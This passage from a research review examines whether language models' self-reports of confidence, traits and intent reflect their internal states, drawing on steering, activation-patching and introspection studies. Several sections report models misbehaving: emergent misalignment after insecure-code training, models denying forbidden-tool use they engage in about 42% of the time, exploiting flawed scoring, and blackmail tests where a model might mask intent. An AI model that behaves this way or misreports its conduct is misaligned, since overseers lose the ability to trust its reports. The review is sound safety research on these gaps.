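If the 25% is roughly right, the usual high values are not a fixed feature of the model. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so it falls back on a typical confidence figure. In experiments with examples, a shift from 85% to 55% could therefore depend on whether the model has already written its answer. Researchers should keep the order of answer and confidence the same in every condition.

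### Experts, laymen and other personas

Xu and colleagues then added personas to the answer-free prompt. They described a person, "A", as an expert in the subject, a layman or someone chosen at random, and asked the model how many questions A could answer. They separately told the model to answer the questions as A. The models overestimated experts and underestimated laymen, but their own accuracy stayed much the same in either role.

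The confidence question was about A, so this was not strictly a self-report. It was reasonable for the model to predict that an expert would know more than a layman, but it failed to predict that its own answers would hardly change between the two roles.

In a second experiment, the prompt gave the model a race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their performance in every demographic role, by amounts that varied between groups, while GPT-4o's estimates were more even. The effect of Asian personas is less clear. According to the study's introduction, models were more confident as an Asian persona than as other races, but the conclusion lists Asian personas among those that made most models underconfident.

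These results fit the idea that a model infers from the prompt what kind of speaker to imitate. If so, a persona might affect the model's stated confidence in the same way as several examples from a hesitant speaker.

### A model's own earlier answers

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether this changes the model's confidence over five turns. Three models each received five factual, five technical and five open-ended questions. After its first answer to each question, the model received four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate or explain its reasoning.

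Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 points between the first and fifth turns. Almost all of the drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points, from about 87% to 78%. When Claude answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, its confidence fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.7 points over the five turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither change was statistically significant. No model's confidence changed on factual questions, where it was already close to 100%.

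Anchoring doesn't explain the drop in Claude's stated confidence. If its first report was 87%, that value was both the anchor and the default, so all four predictions are that the report wouldn't change. The follow-ups may have prompted doubt, since one of them asked what the model was most and least confident about.

The evidence is also thin. The open-ended result depends on five questions, and it is unclear how Harshavardhan measured confidence at each turn. According to the paper, the figures came from asking the model what it was most and least confident about, but each conversation included that question only once.

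Harshavardhan also reports that Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the questions again in a new conversation, and treats this as natural improvement. But nothing carries over between conversations, so Gemini could not have learned from its first attempt. The change probably comes from how the study scored the answers, which makes its other calibration results hard to trust.

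### How much rewording changes the figure

If rewording the question changes a model's stated confidence as much as adding examples does, the effect of the examples is hard to interpret. Meyer and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by keeping each model's answer fixed and asking about it again with two new prompts. One was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%.

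Individual reports moved by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 points, depending on the model and the prompt. Between 4% and 9% moved by at least 20 points, and a similar share crossed an 80% threshold. A system that passes answers below 80% to a human would therefore treat some identical answers differently because of the wording alone.

Asking for confidence in a separate message made a bigger difference to DeepSeek Flash. It got 91% of the questions right, and the confidence it stated alongside its answers had a calibration error of under 3 points, so that confidence must have averaged at least 88%. When Meyer and colleagues asked for its confidence in a second message, the average was 78%.

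Xia and colleagues found much less variation, but they changed a different part of the prompt. They worded the instruction to answer the question in ten different ways and compared the confidence a model stated when its answers were equivalent. The standard deviation was typically only 1 or 2 points. This stability is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that always states 90% would also look perfectly stable, and these models' confidence barely changed even when their answers did.

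### An experiment that varies the examples

None of these studies varied the confidence values in the examples from plausible to extreme, so they can't show which of the four predictions is right. A suitable experiment could adapt the earlier design for anchors and outside facts as follows.

1. Measure a model's default confidence and its spread for each of a fixed set of answers. Include answers with low defaults as well as high ones, because a report that starts at 95% has almost no room to rise.
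2. Write one set of example questions and answers, and change only their stated confidence, using 95%, 75%, 55%, 25% and 5%.
3. Repeat the test with 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples.
4. Ask for confidence in several different wordings and use the same ones in every condition.
5. Include a control in which the examples have no confidence figures.

The control is necessary because longer prompts can affect a model regardless of their content. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev's *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages shortened it by about half. If confidence fell after 64 worked examples, the prompt's length could be the cause.

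The example questions also need to vary in difficulty. A confidence of 5% may seem implausible because the model rarely states such a low value, or because it doesn't fit the example. For instance, 5% would be a strange confidence to give for the answer that Paris is the capital of France, but it would make sense for a guess about an obscure battle. A researcher could separate the two reasons by pairing each confidence value with both easy and hard questions.

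In the invented figures for the four predictions, levelling off and a shrinking share differed by only 2 points with examples at 55%, but by 8 points with examples at 25%. If wording and chance make the change in each report vary by about 10 points, averaging over 100 independent questions reduces the standard error to about 1 point, which is small enough to detect the 8-point difference reliably but not the 2-point one.

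Averages could hide occasional complete copying, as with the planted drug doses, so the researcher should also record how often the model repeats the example's exact value, whether it still reports higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and whether the probability of the answer itself changes under the same prompt.

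## Experiments on reported traits, risk-taking and intent

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against the right answers, and its claims to be cautious, honest or harmless against what it does. If leading context makes a cautious model describe itself as a gambler, its later choices may show whether the context changed its behaviour or only its description of itself.

### Steering reports and choices separately

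The clearest evidence that a model's self-reports can differ from its behavior is from an experiment that used no in-context examples. In *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied the same steering while a model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a risk-taking game, so different steering could not explain any mismatch between the two.

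The experiments used two games that psychologists give to people, along with two questionnaires. In one game, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. Each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. One questionnaire covered broad personality traits, and the other had direct questions about willingness to do risky things.

The steering directions came from three kinds of source. Some came from descriptions of a person's disposition, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", or from personality profiles that never mentioned risk. Others came from the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on boards where it tended to turn over more cards with its activations on boards where it tended to turn over fewer. The rest came from task instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible".

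The table gives the number of cells, where a cell is one way of building a direction, tested in one model on one game or questionnaire. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | 0 of 40 cells | 31 of 40 cells |
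| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 cells | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 cells | 24 of 32 cells |

Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker therefore did not make it take risks. Directions built from the model's own choices changed its behaviour most, but only 7% of that effect transferred to the other game, so they did not represent a general tendency to take risks either.

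Task instructions seem to be the exception, since they changed both. But when Kocielnik, Song and colleagues removed surface cues, such as the task's wording and references to large quantities, from these directions, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. An instruction to flip many cards may work largely by making the model more likely to produce large numbers.

They also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-reports. When both pointed the same way, behaviour and reports moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed one, reports and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model can report more caution while taking more risks.

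The different sources ranked similarly when the researchers put the material in the prompt instead of using it for steering, though examples in a prompt might still work differently from steering. Examples of a character calling itself a thrill-seeker could therefore plausibly change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its choices, but this experiment did not test that.

### Why reports and behaviour agree within one conversation

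Other experiments have found good agreement between reports and behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that some of this agreement depends on asking for the report and the behaviour in the same conversation. They gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioural tasks. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour. Only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully, were better predictors.

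The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and measured how well its answers predicted its behaviour across those combinations. They then repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
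| Sycophancy (yielding to others' views) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The agreement between reported and actual sycophancy disappeared when the task was not in the same conversation as the questionnaire, mainly because the models behaved differently. Their self-reports were fairly consistent across the two settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for their behaviour was −0.02. The earlier agreement apparently arose because answering the questionnaire influenced how the models then behaved in the task.

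A shared context can do this in two ways. First, questions about a policy, such as standing firm under pressure, can act as a weak instruction to follow it. The model's answers also stay in the text it is continuing, and a speaker who has just promised to stand firm will usually do so in the next few lines. Second, a model may endorse whatever policy the questions describe, in which case the wording of the questionnaire determines both the report and the behaviour. Similarly, in Cervone and Peake's experiment, seeing an arbitrary number changed both the students' self-assessments and their persistence.

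On implicit bias, behaviour was almost identical in the two settings. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes then showed more of them, so the correlation was negative. A report can therefore predict behaviour consistently and still be misleading if taken at face value.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude 4.5 Haiku's overall correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.65 when the conversations were separate, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

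Kocielnik, Han and colleagues also gave the models 30 different personas. The personas generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive correlation still lacked one.

Suppose a researcher shows a model cautious self-descriptions as in-context examples, asks it to describe itself, and then gives it the card game in the same conversation. If the model says it is cautious and flips few cards, the examples may have produced both. The researcher needs to run the game in a separate conversation, without the examples or the model's report.

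### Self-descriptions after training

Training can change what a model says about itself even when the prompt contains nothing to copy. Lindsey describes work in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of data) to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked how they tend to choose between two lotteries, the models answered "Risk-seeking".

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a more demanding test. The researchers fine-tuned models to make choices, such as which of two condos to buy, using randomly generated weights for features of the options. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge of how people buy condos. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then compared these with the weights it reported. According to Lindsey, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported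 their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff applied the same idea to harmful behaviour in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Training on either can make a model harmful in unrelated situations. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmful behaviour, asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful intentions, and had them rate themselves. No prompt included examples of the models' behaviour.

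The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored 0.07 for harmful behaviour and 0 for harmful intentions.

| Training | Harmful behaviour | Harmful intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

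Across the 15 models, harmful behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves can provide useful information about their safety.

The second row of the table shows that after retraining on correct trivia, harmful behaviour fell by about 40%, but stated harmful intentions fell by 90%. Someone who relied on the models' stated intentions would have thought the problem was nearly fixed. The two scores' levels are not directly comparable, because the behaviour score used the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. But this difference doesn't explain why one score fell so much further than the other.

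Some of the results may also have a simpler explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to trivia might choose the harmful intention because it looks like the wrong answer. This would fit the much lower intention score of the models trained on insecure code.

### Training compared with examples in the prompt

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare training with prompts that included examples. The researchers trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions reflecting one of six beliefs, such as being worthless, incapable or capable.

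The models then completed a questionnaire that offered one reply for each belief. On parts of the questionnaire that the training had not covered, they chose the trained belief an average of 16.7% of the time before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterward.

The models' behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" as those trained on the "capable" ones. Their stated confidence was also 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on a nine-point scale, although they knew about as much. Training on reactions written from a belief in one's own worthlessness lowered confidence at least as much in most of the models, so general negativity may explain the lower confidence.

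Wu, Li and colleagues also put the beliefs in the prompt, as a single sentence, as a persona description, or as that description followed by 8, 16 or 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt for each model shifted its questionnaire choices by 7 to 21 points. Prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

The examples had little consistent effect. Adding 16 examples to the persona description strengthened the behavioural effect in seven of the 16 combinations and weakened it in nine. The models never saw the examples without the description, so the study can't show what examples do alone. It also did not vary how plausible the examples were.

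The questionnaire results suggest another difference between training and prompting. A model might choose a reply only because it resembles text the model has seen, so the researchers adjusted for that resemblance. After the adjustment, the trained models still favoured the belief they had learned, but with the persona description in the prompt, the preference for the matching belief fell from 0.28 to 0.02 on their measure. Much of the description's effect on self-reports could therefore come from matching the wording, even though prompts also changed behaviour.

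### A model's own record as examples

In-context examples can also be true. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, including whether they gave in to a user's pushback, broke rules or misused tools. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. They then asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in different situations, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

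The average correlation was 0.04 when the prompt only described the situation. It rose to 0.19 when the prompt also included worked examples with the model's own measured rates in other situations. The examples made the self-reports more accurate, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, achieved 0.28 from the same records.

In a further test, six of the models read either their own record or another model's, and predicted the behaviour of the model it belonged to. The correlation was 0.24 for their own records and 0.25 for others'. The models could learn from the examples but had no advantage when the examples were about themselves, so a more accurate report is not necessarily grounded.

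These results also show a problem with having models ignore implausible examples as a safeguard. In one set of tests, which offered agents a forbidden tool under growing pressure, every model reported that it would never use the tool. The models whose results could be scored actually used it about 42% of the time on average. A model that always answers 0% could therefore reject a truthful example of 42% as implausible, and so ignore evidence of its own behavior.

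Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question that came with its record on these tests when reasoning was off, but answered when reasoning was on. None of the four predictions covers this behavior. An experiment on examples about misconduct should therefore count refusals separately, since leaving them out could make the model look more responsive than it is.

Training the models on their own records did not solve the problem. Some learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described their behaviour before the training.

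### Aims and feelings under leading context

Models' stated preferences can be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. However, the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

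In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that the size of such gaps can depend on how the question is asked, and they criticise the common practice of forcing models to choose between two options. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with earlier studies of behaviour. These studies usually told models to act in specific ways, so the results may show that models follow instructions rather than act on their own preferences.

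One false sentence about a model's identity can change even a preference that looks strong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash associated themselves with positive attributes. When told their real names, both strongly favoured themselves over a rival model. When told that they were the rival, their preference shifted sharply towards it. Gemini's preference for itself dropped to about zero in the main experiment and reversed in three of four variations.

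A tool's description can have a similar effect on reported feelings. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models were given a tool whose description implied that using it should make them feel better, although it did nothing for the task. The models reported feeling better. They may simply have continued the story that the description began. Their reports could also have been accurate, if the description changed the models' state as a placebo can change a patient's. In either case, as the study points out, the reported improvement is not evidence of progress or competence.

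Describing misconduct explicitly can instead make a model more likely to deny that it would engage in it. Blandfort and Pawar asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how often it would exploit a flawed scoring system. Given a general description, it predicted 75% on average. When the prompt explained that this meant choosing an answer the model believed to be wrong to get more points, its prediction fell to 0%.

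Anthropic tested whether interviewers can lead its models. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes automated interviews with seven generations of models about their circumstances. Mythos Preview gave the most consistent answers and was the least susceptible to nudging. It rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases, and in 83% of interviews it warned that training may have made its self-reports unreliable.

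Resistance to nudging is good evidence that a model isn't simply copying from the prompt, but the model could also resist because it has learned a standard answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. A model with a rehearsed answer would easily resist a leading question. A model can also resist anchors just as strongly when it is sure of something false, as Owusu and Feldman's results on outside facts illustrate.

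None of these experiments gave models example answers about their own aims that ranged from believable to absurd. Bigelow and colleagues came closer by varying both the trait and the number of examples in their experiments on persona statements, but they did not check whether the models' behaviour changed. It is therefore still unknown whether plausibility limits the effect of examples on reports of intent.

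### Why intent is the hardest report to check

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check claims about a model's intent. Suppose an AI agent has a chance to blackmail someone and doesn't. It may not want to, it may suspect a test, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in that test. An honest model and a deceptive one could also both say "I would never do that".

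Rare behaviour makes this worse. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in 20 runs of each of 24 conditions, so no correlation between their reports and their behaviour could be calculated. If a model misbehaves in only one of those conditions, and in only 1 in 100 runs of it, 20 runs will miss the misbehaviour 82% of the time.

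Models also have a standard answer to questions about harm. On six sets of tests in which a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Martorell and Bianchi cite earlier work in which models gave more socially desirable questionnaire answers when they could infer that they were being assessed. A flat denial may therefore reveal little about the particular model.

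Suppose that examples change a model's report of how often it takes a forbidden action from "never" to "in 5% of cases", and that its real rate is too low to measure. The examples may have corrected an understated answer, or they may have led the model to report behavior it doesn't have. To help tell which, a researcher could train one model to take the action in 5% of cases and another never to take it, then show both the same examples. If both report 5%, the examples determined the report.

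## Evidence from inside the model about where a report comes from

The text of a self-report does not show whether the model copied it or based it on its own state. Researchers can learn more by changing the model's internal state directly and checking whether the report changes too.

### Activation patching

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in a prompt. Each layer updates these numbers, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In activation patching, a researcher saves the activations from one run and copies some of them into another.

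Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in one answer and 40% in another. A researcher reruns the first question but replaces the activations at one token and one layer with those from the second. If the report drops to 60%, the patch has transferred 0.6 of the 50-point difference. The text hasn't changed, so the patched activations must have caused the drop.

Researchers can also scramble part of the input and then restore the original activations at one location. If the model gives its original report again, that location carried enough information to produce it. Replacing activations with an average tests whether the model needs them to produce the report. A partial effect is harder to interpret because other locations may carry the same information.

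Patching provides stronger evidence than a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from activations), because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that probes could read a model's confidence even at tokens where changing the activations had no effect on its report.

### Where stated confidence is stored

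Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or assesses each answer automatically and retrieves the assessment later. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question and the model's answer, then a line break, instructions for stating confidence and a final colon. At the line break, the model had not yet processed the request for confidence.

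Steering the model towards high or low confidence at the line break nevertheless changed its report. The effect was strongest when the steering was applied in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also swapped the line-break activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's activations with those from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's reported confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no comparable effect, so the line-break activations encoded more than the content of the answer.

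To trace the assessment's route, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed the reported number in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed it in about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The assessment therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But the number stayed the same in nearly four fifths of cases, so there are probably other routes. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the instructions between them also carried the information.

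The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, in the reasoning model Magistral Small and on other kinds of questions.

The stored assessment is more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while its activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer, where Gemma chooses the first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the finished answer rather than record how easily it chose the words. Its activations depend only on the text, so it would store the same assessment if someone else had typed that answer into the same context.

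Worked examples would complicate this process because they come before the real question, so the model has already read several confidence figures by the line break. Those figures could influence the assessment as it forms, or they could affect only the later step at the colon, when the model turns the assessment into a number.

### Confidence and commitment

Confidence also affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) allowed Gemma 3 27B to decline to answer multiple-choice questions. It declined less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. Most of the effect came from a shift in confidence between answering and declining, not from a change in the model's threshold for declining. This is partly expected, because the steering direction came from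 comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with cases where it only slightly did.

In a separate study, Kumaran tested whether stated confidence better predicts correctness or commitment. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. They later decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

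Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict the decision to withhold better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

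The model's activations showed a similar difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, before the prompt had mentioned the option to decline. The AUROC for predicting the answer's correctness was only about 0.66.

A report of 85% may therefore be better evidence of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right. Such a report can be grounded and still be poorly calibrated. Examples of hesitant answers might also make a model less ready to commit to an answer, even if they give it no evidence about the question.

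### Changing the number or the assessment alone

The number a model states can change while the stored assessment stays the same. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced wrong answers that the models were confident in with the right answers, and selected the cases in which confidence fell. They then compared the activations for the two answers in each case and identified a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers.

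They then replaced the output of the ten most important components with an average, but only at the last token of the prompt. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.49 to 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 3B. A change at the last token cannot affect earlier tokens, so it did not alter any assessment stored just after the answer. The lower error does not show that the reports became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

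Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In some puzzles, the clues ruled out only one box, so the model could not know where the object was. It still expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when answering in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence from 1 to 5.

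The researchers identified 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording. Strengthening them slightly more corrected 30 of the 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 numerical errors. The numerical errors persisted because the model gave the rating "5" a probability of about 95% in those cases.

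A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. Similarly, implausible examples may change a model's assessment even if its stated confidence stays at 85%. This result comes from one small model with reasoning turned off, so larger models may behave differently.

### Where anchors act

Owusu and colleagues looked for the pathways that carry an anchor's influence in the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, circuit localisation, treats a model as a network of connected components and estimates how much each connection contributes to an effect. They then kept only the top-ranked connections and measured how much of the anchor's effect these accounted for.

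Within each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and the two sets were nearly interchangeable. The base and instruction-trained versions also shared about two thirds of their top connections, but these sets transferred less well between versions. For low anchors in base Qwen, the model's own top connections accounted for 0.92 of the effect, while those from the instruction-trained version accounted for only 0.29. Transfer was often better for high anchors. A fix for anchoring that targets particular connections may therefore stop working after further training.

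Huang and colleagues had earlier described anchoring as a shallow effect. They patched activations in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where it had shown anchoring, and found that activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues also found that the pathways in Llama were concentrated in the earlier layers, but those in Qwen were mostly in the middle and late layers.

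The result from Huang and colleagues may also show only the point at which information leaves the anchor's own tokens. Once attention has carried the number to a later token, patching the original location has little effect, even if the number still influences the answer. Neither study included self-reports, so we don't know whether confidence figures in examples affect them through the same pathways.

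### Copying or inferring

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, are a likely mechanism for format imitation. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier place where the current token appeared and copy what came next. If a prompt contains several lines reading "Confidence: 55%", such a head would make "55" more likely after the next "Confidence:". If the lines read "25%" instead, it would make "25" more likely, because it matches text regardless of whether the value is plausible. The model may still write a different number if its other components favour one strongly enough.

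Models may also infer what the examples have in common, as they do in the Bayesian account. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate copying from inference in Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged 16 words on a map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and generated long lists by moving at random between neighbouring words. The model could continue a list correctly either by inferring the map or by copying moves from earlier in the list.

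The researchers took pairs of lists, one from each map, that ended in the same word, and copied the activations at that word from one run into the other. This transferred 60% of the preference for the first map's neighbours at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30. In the late layers, it also made the model favour moves that had never appeared in the list receiving the activations. The researchers concluded that copying and inference probably work side by side.

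The patching result is weaker evidence for inference than it seems. The unseen moves were missing from the list that received the activations, but the list that supplied the activations almost certainly included every move, since the lists were 1,400 tokens long and the larger map had only 24 connections. Induction heads in the supplying run could therefore have produced the same prediction.

Steering provides somewhat better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations shifted the model's predictions 0.45 of the way towards the grid, while random directions had almost no effect. However, the shift was much smaller for moves the list had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also cite an analysis by Arditi arguing that induction heads fully explain an earlier version of the experiment.

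### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey requires more than grounding before counting a report as introspective. There are three further criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Internality:** the state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Otherwise, the model could work out its state by reading its own output, as an outside observer could.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact about its state internally, before or while reporting it.

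The last criterion excludes reports that come from a simple impulse to say a word. A model steered towards the word "love" might say "I am thinking about love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey's experiments provide indirect evidence that models meet this criterion but do not demonstrate that they do.

To test for introspection, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation, told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the model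 never claimed to detect one.

Most trials failed. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything but mentioned the concept, as when it said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after Lindsey injected "ocean". Strong injections could make it fixate on the word or produce garbled text. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. The base models falsely reported injections at least as often as they correctly identified them. All of these models are several generations old.

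Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to a report of intent. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model then said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the transcript. But the claim that the word was intentional was false, since the model had not chosen it.

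Gemma's stated confidence meets the grounding criterion, because changing the stored assessment changes the report. It less clearly meets the internality criterion, because the assessment seems to come from the model evaluating the answer it has already written.

### Comparing how a model decides and how it reports

If a report about a decision is grounded, the model should use some of the same mechanisms to make the decision and to describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested this by extending the earlier experiment on learned preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five features, but never trained it to report those weights.

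The model's choices matched the target weights before its reports matched its choices. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Over the same period, the model came to store the preferences five or six layers earlier, perhaps where the parts that produce reports could use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers also made the reports more accurate.

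The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. In each pair, one started from the early version, whose reports were poor, and the other from the later version, whose reports were good. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. This similarity can be calculated without reading the reports.

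The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can distinguish the groups but cannot reliably classify a single model. All the accurate models started from one version and all the inaccurate ones from another, so other differences between those versions may have contributed to the result. A model with accurate reports but low similarity might be describing its choices through some ungrounded process.

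### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether the value in an example overwrites a model's stored confidence or only changes how the model turns that confidence into a number. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 models, and also varied the confidence scores in worked examples. When the examples all had the same score, the models' own scores tended to cluster and followed the answer probabilities less closely. Very high example scores raised the models' scores.

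When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for confidence, accuracy did not change and the answer probabilities changed little. This suggests that stating confidence is largely separate from answering. But the scores in the examples also affected how well the models did the task, so they probably influenced more than the confidence the models stated. The researchers did not alter the models' activations, so they could not trace where in the models the examples had their effect.

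Activation patching could distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose a model reports 85% without examples and 55% after examples that report 25%, while its answer stays the same. The table shows what should happen to the report in each case.

| Test | If the examples changed the stored confidence | If they changed only the choice of number |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the stored confidence from the run without examples into the run with them | Rises towards 85% | Stays near 55% |
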